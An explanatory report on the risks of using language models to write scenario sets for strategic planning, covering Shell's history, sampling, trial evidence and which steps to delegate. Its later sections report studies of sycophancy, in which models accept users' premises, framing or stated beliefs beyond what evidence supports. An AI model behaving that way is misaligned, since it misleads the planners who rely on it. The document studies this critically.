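# Risks of delegating future-scenario generation to language models

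## What scenarios are for and how language models write them

Organisations use scenario planning to prepare for a future they cannot predict. Planners write several scenarios, each an account of how the present could lead to a particular future, then ask how a policy or an investment would fare in each one. The small group of scenarios they consider together is called a scenario set. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made the method famous in the 1970s, and governments use it too. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science set out five scenarios for the future of AI to support policy development.

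Writing a set of scenarios used to take a group of people weeks or months. Many planners now give some or all of the writing to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and have four finished scenarios within minutes. The scenarios usually read well, but planners can't tell from reading them which futures the model left out, and a plan may be weakest against one of those. People in workshops also leave futures out, so the question is which futures a model omits and whether people doing the same job would have included them.

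### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a probability or an estimate for a stated outcome that someone can later check. In the summer of 1981, for example, five prominent US forecasters gave a median forecast of 2.1% growth in national output for 1982, but output fell by 1.8%. Wack (1985) cites this case in *Scenarios*, an account of his years as a planner at Shell. He thinks forecasts are fairly accurate more often than not, because most years resemble the year before. He sees this as dangerous because managers come to rely on forecasts, which then fail at the turning points.

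Giving a range of forecasts does not help much. *The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024) points out that a forecaster can vary a model's assumptions to get high, medium and low outcomes, but all three rest on one fixed view of how the system works. A scenario can change the system itself. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) makes a similar distinction. Predicting one likely outcome can make sense where the parts of a system and their interactions are well understood. For geopolitics or changing lifestyles, planners have to explore a range of distinct outcomes, including some that seem improbable.

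Shell came to scenarios less directly than its reputation suggests. From 1965 the company planned six years ahead, assuming that existing trends would continue. Internal studies then indicated that the oil market would turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market, a change the planning system could not represent. Wack, who then worked for Shell's French company, tried scenarios in 1970. He combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil rules, into four futures that were little use to anyone with a decision to make. A broader set in 1971 covered a wide range of internally consistent futures, but Shell's top management could not use it either.

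Wack's team changed the exercise by researching who would act and why, one oil-producing country at a time. Saudi Arabia, for instance, would soon earn more than its government could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. The team found no major exporter with both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend the revenue. A supply squeeze therefore looked close to certain, and the main uncertainties were its timing and the response to it.

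In September 1972 the planners gave top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, and the three scenarios differed in whether markets, governments or nobody dealt with it. In the B family, oil supply stayed sufficient. The planners used this family mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect that outcome. One B scenario required three miracles: large finds in every oil province at once, producers willing to run down their reserves to suit their customers, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity.

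The embargo came in the autumn of 1973, so a forecast of a disruption in 1975 would have been wrong. The scenario was still useful, because managers who had worked through it had already thought about what a disruption would do to their part of the business. But there were fewer such managers than the legend implies. By Wack's own count, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the 1972 scenarios in the months after he presented them.

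Historians have since been less admiring of the episode. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a study of Shell's scenario archives, calls the method's later fame partly "mythologization" and argues that Shell also used scenarios to persuade governments and the public of its own lasting role. The archives contain almost no mention of the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and according to the study, Shell's scenarios did not address atmospheric carbon dioxide until the late 1980s. Shell's planners had talent, money and time, yet for about twenty years their scenarios left out a future of obvious importance to an oil company. Comparisons with language models should therefore not assume that human scenario planning is ideal.

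### What makes a good scenario, and a good set

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, collect the criteria that planners commonly apply. A single scenario should be:

- **plausible**, meaning that it can happen, however unlikely it may be;
- **internally consistent**, which rules out (in their example) an embargo that stays in force after the cartel behind it has split;
- **relevant** to the decision at hand;
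- **challenging** to what the organisation already expects.

The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, not just be variations on one base case. Three scenarios with high, medium and low oil prices fail this test if the same producers behave the same way in all three.

A planner can check the first four criteria by reading one scenario at a time. Checking the last requires comparing scenarios, and even a careful comparison covers only the futures that somebody wrote down. This matters for delegation because a language model can write scenarios that are excellent individually but form a poor set.

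Planners usually make scenarios differ by choosing drivers, the factors whose possible values distinguish one future from another. The most familiar method, which Wack tried in France, is a matrix of two drivers with two values each. The Government Office for Science describes how to build one in a workshop of at least eight to twelve people. Participants start with a list of ten or more drivers that are both important and highly uncertain, and draw each as a line between two opposite outcomes. They group the lines into two independent clusters and choose one axis from each. The two axes cross to form four quadrants, and the group describes life in each, names it and writes it up. In a project on how British society might reach net zero emissions, one axis ran from low to high economic growth and technological progress, and the other from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions.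 The four futures were named Slow Lane Society, Self-Preservation Society, Metropolitan Society and Atomised Society.

The recipe guarantees four different corners, but it also confines the set to two dimensions, so the result depends heavily on which two are chosen. Wack thought that crossing obvious uncertainties mostly produced obvious answers. There are also far more possible futures than any matrix suggests. Six countries form 15 pairs, and if each pair may be at war or at peace, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. Most are of no interest. Abdelwahed and colleagues had a program search for those that could arise from the situation of January 2021 through at most five events, and it found eight. A workshop normally ends with three to five narratives. Every set leaves out nearly all possible futures, so a small set is not a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem when the selection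 process repeatedly leaves out the same kind of future.

### How a language model produces a scenario

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the opening lines of a report on energy in 2050, it continues in the style of such reports. In post-training, developers train the base model further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automated graders prefer. This produces the assistant that most planners use.

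At each step the model computes a score for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random picking is called sampling. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens.

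Suppose, for example, that an energy scenario can open in only three ways, and that at a temperature of 1 the model gives them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at a temperature of 2 they become about 52%, 28% and 20%. The same opening is the most likely at all three temperatures, and an opening with a negligible score stays rare at any ordinary setting.

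If a planner sends the same request four times at a temperature of 1, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that the third opening never appears and a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that all four stories begin with the first. Asking for four scenarios in a single reply is different because the model has the first story in its context when it writes the second, and can steer away from it. In both cases, the planner sees only a few draws from the distribution.

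### Who already delegates this work

The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* is a guide for government strategists from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. Two of its staff had strategy meetings coming up and, in their words, "minutes, not weeks". They mapped their own situation by hand, which took about half the available time, and gave the rest to a language model in seven prompts:

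1. The user describes the organisation, the players it deals with and the wider factors around it.
2. The model lists the most important objectives of the organisation's strategy.
3. The model lists changes among those players that could disrupt the objectives.
4. The model lists the most surprising and impactful political, economic, technological, social or environmental changes that could do the same.
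5. The model combines elements of these lists into four contrasting, coherent stories with catchy names.
6. The model writes two strategic questions for each story.
7. The model puts everything into a table for a briefing document.

The guide is aimed at experienced practitioners and acknowledges its limits. It recommends the results for informal internal discussion, asks users to check them for bias, and tells them to correct each answer and add their own material before going on. Its motto is "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you", but the prompts leave some of the thinking to the model. In the third and fourth prompts, the model proposes the changes that might matter, and in the fifth it decides which of them to combine. This choice of drivers determines which futures can appear in the scenarios. A user with a good list from earlier research can repair the model's list, but a user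 in a hurry, for whom the method exists, may have nothing to add. The guide also suggests using the stories to start a workshop conversation, where the first stories people hear can make their later ideas more similar, an effect called anchoring.

Companies have divided the work between people and models differently. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes how the insurer Unum's British subsidiary prepared its strategy in early 2025. Staff first identified the "ghost scenario", the unspoken future that the existing strategy assumed. In a day-long workshop, employees and outside participants then mapped chains of events that could lead to a different future by 2040. The resulting scenarios were built around two uncertainties: whether AI would mainly displace jobs or create skilled ones, and how far government would intervene.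 A language model wrote the narratives for the ghost scenario and three alternatives only after this work, although the team had used models earlier to find sources. The authors estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce the narratives and videos by 40% at Unum and by 50% at Fazer, a Finnish food company. Two of the four authors work at those companies, so these figures are best read as the users' own impression.

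The best figures on how common this is come from *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a World Economic Forum white paper produced with the OECD. It draws on a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63% of those users applied it to developing scenarios, or roughly four in ten of all respondents. The respondents belonged to three professional networks and may well be keener on new tools than other practitioners, but the survey is more than a year old and use has probably grown since.

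The same respondents valued AI mainly for saving time, which led the benefits at 39%, compared with 12% for new ideas. Among the reservations, 30% concerned the quality of the output, which respondents described as unreliable, shallow or unoriginal, and 10% concerned bias and narrowness, which they blamed on English-language, Western and historical data. These answers are impressions, since nobody in the survey measured a set of scenarios. Half of the respondents used off-the-shelf tools, and the most popular were a few general assistants such as Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If one of these assistants tends to omit certain possibilities, many organisations could miss them at the same time, which is less likely when each organisation runs its own workshop.

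The results also depend on what people ask for. Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025), in *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, studied innovation managers who used ChatGPT for foresight. Some delegated the task completely, some looked for confirmation of their beliefs, and some retrieved information to support their own thinking. The choice affected the depth and diversity of the exercise, and whether the model challenged or reinforced the managers' assumptions.

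### How a set can fail

Any narrowing in the range of scenarios has three main possible causes. A model's answers may concentrate on a few likely ones even when many good answers exist, which researchers call mode collapse. The text and ratings used to train a model may make it favour some content by default, a leaning called its training-data prior. A model may also agree with the views or framing in a request, a tendency known as sycophancy, and so repeat planners' own expectations back to them.

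A set of scenarios can be damaged in different ways, which are easy to confuse. The most obvious is too little variety, as when four scenarios have different titles and characters but the same underlying story.

It is harder to spot when scenarios vary in the wrong places. Shell's 1971 scenarios differed widely in economic growth, taxes and fuels, yet in all four the oil-producing governments raised their tax take at the same scheduled negotiation in 1975. By 1973 the planners no longer relied on a date and had managers prepare for an oil shock before, during or after an economic downturn. The opposite mistake is to vary something already settled. In Wack's example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach the cities downstream within days. Adding a scenario in which the flood never arrives would make the set more varied without improving the planning.

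Finally, a set of scenarios may include the right futures but assign them the wrong probabilities. Many planners refuse to assign any, and Ramirez and colleagues follow an approach that calls for scenarios that are "plausible, not probable". But people who have to divide a budget between four futures will still weigh them somehow, and they can easily overrate a well-told story. The three-miracles scenario, for example, depended on finding enough oil in every province. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each one. For just three independent provinces, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3³, or less than 3%.

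## Choosing which parts of the work to give the model

Planners can delegate only part of a scenario exercise to a model. Most exercises go through seven steps, and a model can take part in any of them. Planners settle the question the scenarios should help answer, then scan for changes that might affect the answer. They pick a few drivers from the results and combine values of those drivers into outlines of different futures. Someone turns each outline into a narrative. The group then criticises the drafts and chooses which scenarios to keep. In practice people go back and forth between steps, but each step mostly uses the previous step's output.

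### Where a narrow model does most harm

A workshop in the Swedish municipality of Borås illustrates how much the early steps determine. *Co-Creating the Future with AI* (Persson, Amann and colleagues) describes how ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company created scenarios for the future of recycling. They used a morphological box, a table that lists themes and the directions each might take. Five of the seven themes, such as product design and digital tracking, had two possible directions each. The other two, energy supply and responsibility for waste, had three each. Picking one direction per theme gives 2⁵ × 3², or 288, possible outlines.

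If a model had drawn up this box and left out energy, there would still have been 96 outlines, and the managers could have picked four that differed sharply. None would have prepared the company for an energy shortage, however carefully someone wrote it up. A bad narrative does much less damage, because someone can rewrite it from the same outline.

Methods without a language model have the same weakness. Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied their search program to shipping routes. Their description of the Panama Canal left out carrying cargo across the country by rail, so the program could not have produced that option however long it ran. Maersk began doing this for one of its services in January 2024, after a drought had cut traffic through the canal.

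Choosing the question comes even earlier, and people often get it wrong themselves. At Fazer, the Finnish food company, managers first discussed what they would do if sales volumes or margins fell sharply. Ramirez and colleagues report that these questions were too focused on the company itself, and the team moved on to what might change around it, such as its key markets or the raw materials it depends on. If the team had given a model the first questions, it would probably have written good answers, and the team might have stopped there.

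The last step, choosing which drafts to keep, can also undo earlier work. If a model ranks ten drafts by plausibility and keeps four, it is likely to drop the strangest futures, which may be the ones the organisation hasn't thought about.

Critique is different because people already have work for the model to critique. They lose a few minutes reading a useless objection, and if the model misses an objection, they are roughly where they would have been without the model. A narrow model therefore does the least harm when its output adds to human work, and the most when it supplies a list that nobody else draws up. This reasoning is based on how the steps depend on one another, and none of the trials below tested it by handing over one step at a time.

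### What people manage without a model

Human workshops are a modest standard to beat. Abdelwahed and colleagues list their shortcomings, drawing partly on earlier reviews. A workshop produces few narratives and considers only the factors it has time for. Its members may have tunnel vision and favour the futures that feel most familiar, and they can rarely repeat the exercise when conditions change. Judging from long experience rather than measurement, Lang and Ramírez (2024) add in *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* that business leaders tend to work with a single, implicit view of the future.

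People are also easy to steer. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which giving managers, executives and postgraduate students real but one-sided views of the business environment greatly changed the scenarios they developed. So a facilitator who picks the background reading can have much the same influence as a model that proposes the drivers.

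There is little evidence that scenario planning reduces such biases, though advocates often present it as a remedy. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on managerial judgement, all with students. Two measured confidence and gave opposite results. In the third, Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that the method reduced framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same facts are worded differently. Phadnis and colleagues then ran three field experiments with working experts and found that using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered their confidence overall.

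Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, complain more broadly that most writers on scenario planning assert that the method works but rarely test how its recommended features contribute. In a 2013 survey cited in McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning*, 40% of respondents said scenario planning had little effectiveness. McKinsey also observes that managers who know the method assume they can hand it to subordinates. Delegation was a problem before language models, and a junior team in a hurry may also fail to produce a wide set of scenarios.

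### Trials in which people chose and the model wrote

*The Time Machine* (Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest trial, which tested a tool of the same name built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its six workshops had 222 participants, including academics, environmentalists and hospital executives. Each group wrote a hypothesis about the future and picked up to four drivers from a deck of 80 cards describing global trends. GPT-4 turned these into a narrative and listed the main challenges. Participants then answered yes or no to whether each scenario generated debate and whether it contributed new ideas.

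The workshops produced 198 scenarios. Weighted by the number of scenarios in each workshop, about 77% generated debate and 68% contributed new ideas. These shares rose from 47% and 52% in the first workshop to 82% and 100% in the last, which produced only 11 scenarios. The cause of the improvement is unclear because the team revised the prompt twice, and the topics, the participants and the way groups formed their hypotheses also changed. Across the four workshops that used the final prompt, the share of scenarios with new ideas still ranged from 50% to 100%.

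The participants' comments are more informative about the range of the scenarios than the percentages are. Some complained that the stories kept returning to rural settings, or that technology always solved the problem. One group entered its most catastrophic hypothesis and still found the result "overly optimistic". The team added settings for location and level of optimism, with mixed results. In the final workshop, a participant remarked that scenarios came out similar whatever timeframe the group set. A deck of 80 cards allows about 1.6 million hands of four, so a shortage of possible inputs is unlikely to explain the similarity. However, the cards described established trends, so a rare shock could enter a scenario only if participants wrote it into their hypothesis.

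Hospital executives in the fourth workshop had the opposite reaction, and one said there was no need to test another scenario because the first "perfectly reflects what we want". In the fifth, facilitators noticed that groups often wanted to stay with the first scenario they received. A group that stops at one agreeable future has not done scenario planning. These workshops still scored well for new ideas (79% and 69%), and neither of the two questions measured whether groups had considered more than one future.

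In Borås, the managers split into two groups, and each group chose one direction for every theme. Facilitators typed the choices into ChatGPT 3.5 while the managers attended a presentation, then refined the drafts with further prompts. Persson and colleagues note that the two scenarios came out somewhat similar in style and wording, which they attribute to similar inputs. The published prompts support this explanation, since the two groups made the same choice on four of the seven themes. In both futures, reuse increases and recycling goes as far as possible. The two example scenarios the researchers had prepared beforehand differed on all seven themes, so the managers' choices explain much of why the two futures differed so little.

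The model also contributed its own judgements. In one of the prepared scenarios, producers and private companies manage most waste, treat it as a critical resource and design products that are easier to recycle. In one of the managers' scenarios, the same arrangement leads to "a lack of coordination and efficiency". Other drivers differed between the two, but neither prompt specified whether private management would work well. Some managers noticed that ChatGPT had presented at least one trend they considered bad as good news, and the disagreement started a discussion. Such judgements would have been easy to miss without the list of chosen drivers to compare against the story.

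Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. On a five-point scale, their average ratings were 4.3 for whether ChatGPT added value, 3.8 for their feeling of ownership and 3.5 for the clarity of the method. Half of them thought the scenario they had helped to create captured the future best. Persson and colleagues take this as a sign that creating a scenario does not bias people towards it. But there were four scenarios, so only about a quarter would be expected to pick their own by chance, and six answers are too few to show whether such a bias exists.

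*The As-If Machine* (2026) compares the text people wrote in policy scenarios with the AI suggestions they accepted. The AI text mostly supplied the structure of the situation and its physical details, while people tended to supply the first-person view and the emotion, especially nervousness. Given one passage of each kind, a simple classifier could tell which was which about 91% of the time for scenarios on science funding and 94% for satellite cybersecurity. Planners who leave the narratives entirely to a model may therefore get scenarios that describe events clearly but don't convey well how it feels to live through them.

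### Using the model to attack assumptions

Fazer and the insurer Unum also used models for critique. Both began with the ghost scenario, the future assumed in the existing strategy. Fazer's planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 shared assumptions. In a two-day workshop, 20 senior staff worked through eight of them. Unum's strategy team drew its list of assumptions from internal documents and executives' views, and the strategy director chose two to explore.

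Unum then asked a model to act as an expert scenario planner and give arguments for and against an assumption, with links to sources. Staff consulted the original documents before relying on its answers. Fazer asked a model for a second opinion on its draft scenarios, including reasons why each future might not be plausible, and had outside experts review the drafts. In both companies, people had already written down the claims they asked the model to challenge, so they could judge whether an objection applied to those claims.

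The exercise seems to have changed some minds. Fazer had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions, but in one of its new scenarios, countermeasures fail and the crops the company depends on suffer badly. The account of the case does not separate the model's contribution from the workshop's.

The method is limited because planners can challenge only the assumptions they identify. A model could search strategy documents for unstated ones, and this looks fairly safe to delegate because people can check each suggestion against the text. Another of Fazer's prompts, "Make this alternative future description more captivating", looks less safe because readers may well believe a more captivating story more, even though it is no more plausible.

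### Three ways of using ChatGPT

Zoccarato and colleagues link each of the three ways in which innovation managers used ChatGPT to a different result:

- **Full delegation** serves to explore ideas that are new to the manager.
- **Confirmation of beliefs** expands ideas the manager already had. The scenario gains detail, but the assumptions under it stay in place.
- **Cognitive support** means going back and forth, so that the manager fits new information into an existing picture and revises the picture along the way.

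Full delegation is associated with novelty, possibly because an idea can be new to one manager even if the model usually gives it to anyone who asks.

Zoccarato and colleagues also found that ChatGPT was good at combining trends into a coherent whole, and that its narratives dealt more with broad dynamics than with single events or individual characters. This could be a drawback, because events such as oil embargoes result from decisions by particular people. Shell's planners made progress only when they asked what particular governments would do and why.

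Of the three, confirmation is probably the riskiest for the range of scenarios in a set, because it feels like collaboration. The hospital executives who wanted no second scenario had written the hypothesis and chosen the drivers themselves, and the model turned these into a finished story. Full delegation also has drawbacks for the user. *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight* (Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni, 2026) reports an experiment with 252 professionals in which moderate use of AI strengthened the link between foresight and innovative behaviour, while heavy use and no use both weakened it.

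### What the trials measured

Most of this evidence concerns usefulness. The Time Machine team asked about debate and new ideas, the Borås team asked about value and ownership, and the company cases give estimates of time saved. Coppoletta, Bechthold and Filice (2026) had 18 students in six teams try a process supported by three AI tools, and also assessed how useful the tools were. A scenario can give a group new ideas even if every other group received much the same scenario. To find out whether a model narrows the range of scenarios, researchers need a similar group doing the same task without a model.

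*Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) reports on four-hour workshops with 32 managers from three Taiwanese firms. One group used whiteboards and sticky notes, and two used an assistant built on Google's Gemini. The AI groups listed an average of 25.5 distinct driving forces, compared with 14 in the other group, and 12.5 strategic options, compared with 7, but every group finished with three scenarios.

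These numbers deserve little weight. Only one workshop ran without AI, and each condition involved different firms, so differences between the firms may explain the gap. Wu reports a p-value of 0.055 for the driving forces (the chance of a gap at least this large if the tool made no difference), but the published averages and spread imply about 0.23. A longer list may also contain many variations on one theme. Still, the result suggests that if a model doubles the number of drivers and the group has room for only three scenarios, more may depend on how people combine and choose the drivers.

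A second comparison, *Envisioning the future through AI* (Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri, 2025), was less encouraging. Participants in healthcare innovation created scenarios with and without ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT scenarios were often more optimistic and less critical of technology than those from traditional methods. Directive prompts led to excessive optimism, while exploratory prompts led to more balanced scenarios. These findings match the complaints about the Time Machine, which came from different people using a different procedure.

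The models in the Time Machine and Borås trials are now several generations old, so their results are best treated as historical evidence. The same applies to *AI-assisted scenario generation for strategic planning* (2023), which concluded that such tools could provide raw material but were unlikely to replace scenario writers entirely. Current models write better and can work through far more background material, so complaints about shallow drafts are probably out of date. Complaints about optimism and sameness may still apply, since a more capable model can still tend to produce the same few futures.

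### Dividing the work

The evidence is enough for a cautious division of labour. People should write their own list of drivers before they see the model's, because the priming studies suggest that whatever comes first will shape the rest. The model can then add to the list. The OECD's quick method instead starts from the model's list.

Combining drivers doesn't require a language model. A spreadsheet can list all 288 outlines from the Borås box, and a program like the one Abdelwahed and colleagues built can pick out those that a chain of events could lead to. Starting from January 2021, their program found eight futures, which included wars between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. All three wars broke out by the end of 2025. The researchers built the program afterwards, so hindsight may have influenced what they put into it, but the search itself doesn't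 favor familiar futures.

None of these trials compared one division of labour with another, so the table below is a judgement about where the risks lie.

| Step | Main risk if a model does it alone | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The model elaborates a badly chosen question | The people who will make the decision |
| Scanning | Well-documented changes crowd out the rest, and nobody sees the gap | People and model separately, then people merge the lists |
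| Drivers | One missing driver removes a whole group of futures | People, with the model suggesting additions |
| Combinations | The model offers a few typical outlines out of hundreds | A spreadsheet or program lists them, and people select |
| Narratives | The story adds optimism or blame that the outline did not contain | The model drafts, and people check against the outline |
| Critique | Objections are generic, or rest on sources that do not support them | The model starts, and people verify |
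| Choice | The least familiar future drops out | People |

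## Wording the request without building in the answer

Whichever steps planners delegate, the person who writes the request usually has a view on the decision. Suppose a port company is considering a second container terminal, and its strategy director asks a model for scenarios of trade in 2040. If she asks for four futures in which the terminal loses money, the model should write them. If she mentions that the port's largest customer has just cancelled its contract, the scenarios should probably become more pessimistic, because the news is relevant to future trade. But if she says only that she has a bad feeling about the terminal, she has given the model neither an instruction nor a fact about trade. A colleague who feels optimistic about the terminal should get much the same scenarios, and if his are more optimistic, the model is being sycophantic.

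In scenario work, sycophancy is the part of a model's response to the user's views that neither an instruction nor evidence can account for. It is sometimes hard to distinguish from a reasonable response to evidence. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for probabilities in short invented situations and added one favourable or unfavourable sentence, for example that a founder had ten years of industry experience or had never run a startup. The gap between the two versions was 20.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. A careful human forecaster would also respond to news about the founder's experience, so the gap may not be an effect of framing. When the researchers changed only whether the situation concerned a stranger, "you" or a friend, the effect was under 2 points.

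### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation is preference training, a stage of post-training also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of two answers to the same request they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that both people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. If people who write worried requests choose the darker answer slightly more often, the reward model learns to score dark answers to such requests highly, and training makes those answers more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this process formally.

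*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how much of the problem starts in preference training. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from raw text and example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Even the base models tended to accept a user's premise.

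This doesn't rule out preference training as a cause. Larger models may behave differently, and some of the example answers may have come from more sycophantic models that had been through preference training. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) also reports results for a larger open model that fit the older account better. Stating a preference raised that model's agreement by 19 points before preference training and by 42 points after it. The origin matters to planners mainly because a base model may also accept their premises.

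### How readily models accept a premise

Most measurements come from personal advice, factual questions and everyday choices, so they are indirect evidence about future scenarios. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of tests by Cheng and colleagues, directly measures how often models accept a user's premise. When asked for advice, eight models accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% of their responses. They also used indirect language 87% of the time, compared with 20% for people.

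A high rate of acceptance doesn't prove flattery, because the user's framing may be sound. In *FIGS* (2026), correct replies also got high framing scores on Cheng and colleagues' test. Anthropic looked for more overt signs, such as praise beyond an idea's merit or unwillingness to push back, and found sycophancy in only 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was higher for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%) (quoted in Willison, 2026). The 90% and 9% figures are compatible, because a model can be willing to disagree and still accept a question's premises. Premise acceptance is the more relevant measure for scenarios, where users rarely ask the model to agree with anything.

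How often a model accepts a user's framing also depends on how the user reaches it. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong and sent each one to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, through both the chat website and the programming interface (API). ChatGPT accepted the poster's framing 29.9 percentage points more often on the website than through the API. Gemini accepted it 4.5 points less often on the website, and DeepSeek showed no significant difference. Planners mostly use the chat products, but 96% of the 113 studies in a review that Klem and Peters cite tested models mainly through the API. Published rates may therefore be wrong for the chat products, and they are probably too low for ChatGPT.

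### Which wordings matter

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute experiment, varied the form of a request while keeping its content fixed. The researchers rewrote each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. Two grading models scored replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy. Replies to the questions showed almost none, while replies to the matching claims scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the claims, convictions drew the most sycophancy and plain statements the least.

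Wording a request with "we" may bias the answer more than wording it with "I". Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open-weight models 42,000 factual questions, with and without a wrong suggestion. When the prompt attributed the wrong answer to "we" and then asked what "we" think, accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.28. Attributing the same error to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 0.16. Users' claims to expertise or authority made little difference. Wrong suggestions affected larger models less, so the drop is probably smaller in the strongest current models. Still, planners often paste strategy documents into requests, and those documents use "we expect" repeatedly.

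Sounding unsure doesn't solve the problem. Parikh asked 106 models, some released as recently as autumn 2026, about 20 personal decisions such as naming a cat. The models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 points more often than with the same sentence ending in "right?". This seems to conflict with Dubois and colleagues' finding that certainty increases sycophancy, but the experiments are hard to compare. One graded whole replies and the other counted yeses, and "maybe" partly changes what the user is asking. Their practical advice is still compatible. In Parikh's test, writing "I've settled on Luna" before a neutral question raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. Turning a claim into a question therefore helps only if the rest of the text also leaves out the preference.

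Probabilities also move with the wording. In their main test, Cho and Koshiyama described 60 situations and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure, which should add up to 100%. They scored each model by

$$\text{skew} = P(\text{success}) - \bigl(100 - P(\text{failure})\bigr)$$

and called a positive score optimism. Fourteen of 16 models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −5.1 and −7.7. The label is doubtful. The formula is just the sum of the two answers minus 100, so it treats success and failure alike. A model that answers 60% and 55% scores +15, and so does one that answers 55% and 60%, while a thorough optimist who answers 90% and 10% scores zero. A safer reading is that most models overrate whichever outcome the question names. Asking how likely the terminal is to fail may by itself push the estimate up.

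In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether to go ahead with a choice, describing the same odds either as, for example, a 60% chance of a good outcome or as a 40% chance of not getting it. The answer (yes, no or uncertain) changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 22% for the steadiest model to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. Nearly all of these changes were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases flipped between yes and no. In a smaller trial, putting the probability into one standard form cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7% of cases. Planners who include odds in a request can do something similar by always giving both the chance of a good outcome and the chance of not getting it.

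### What people and models contribute to a shared story

A request often begins a longer exchange in which planner and model write together. *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2026) examines such exchanges in fiction. Two partners took turns adding about 27 words to a story, for up to ten rounds. Human pairs wrote 36 of the stories, human-model pairs wrote 97, and models paired with copies of themselves wrote 80. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. Every partner got the same instruction to continue from where the other had left off.

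The researchers used a separate language model to score how surprising each turn was. The score, $s$, is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the turn's tokens, where $p$ is the probability the scoring model gave to each token. In the mixed pairs, knowing the story so far removed 53% of the surprise from the models' turns but only 30% from the people's. People therefore introduced more that the story had not prepared for. To see whether new material lasted, the researchers measured how much each turn helped to predict the partner's reply:

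$$\text{uptake} = 1 - \frac{s(\text{reply, given the story so far and this turn})}{s(\text{reply, given only the story so far})}$$

| Who wrote the turn | Uptake when a person replied | Uptake when a model replied |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| Model | 12.0% | 38.4% |

In one story, a person had a blue whale change its nature and climb onto land. The model kept the idea and described how light the whale's body felt and how its flippers gripped the rocks. Fundal and colleagues conclude that people introduce surprising material that persists, while models elaborate and stabilise what is already there.

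In the table, however, uptake depends more on who replies than on who wrote the turn. Models built heavily on whatever they received, while people built on much less of it, even from each other. Models also took up more of a person's surprises than other people did, though the measure covers only the very next turn.

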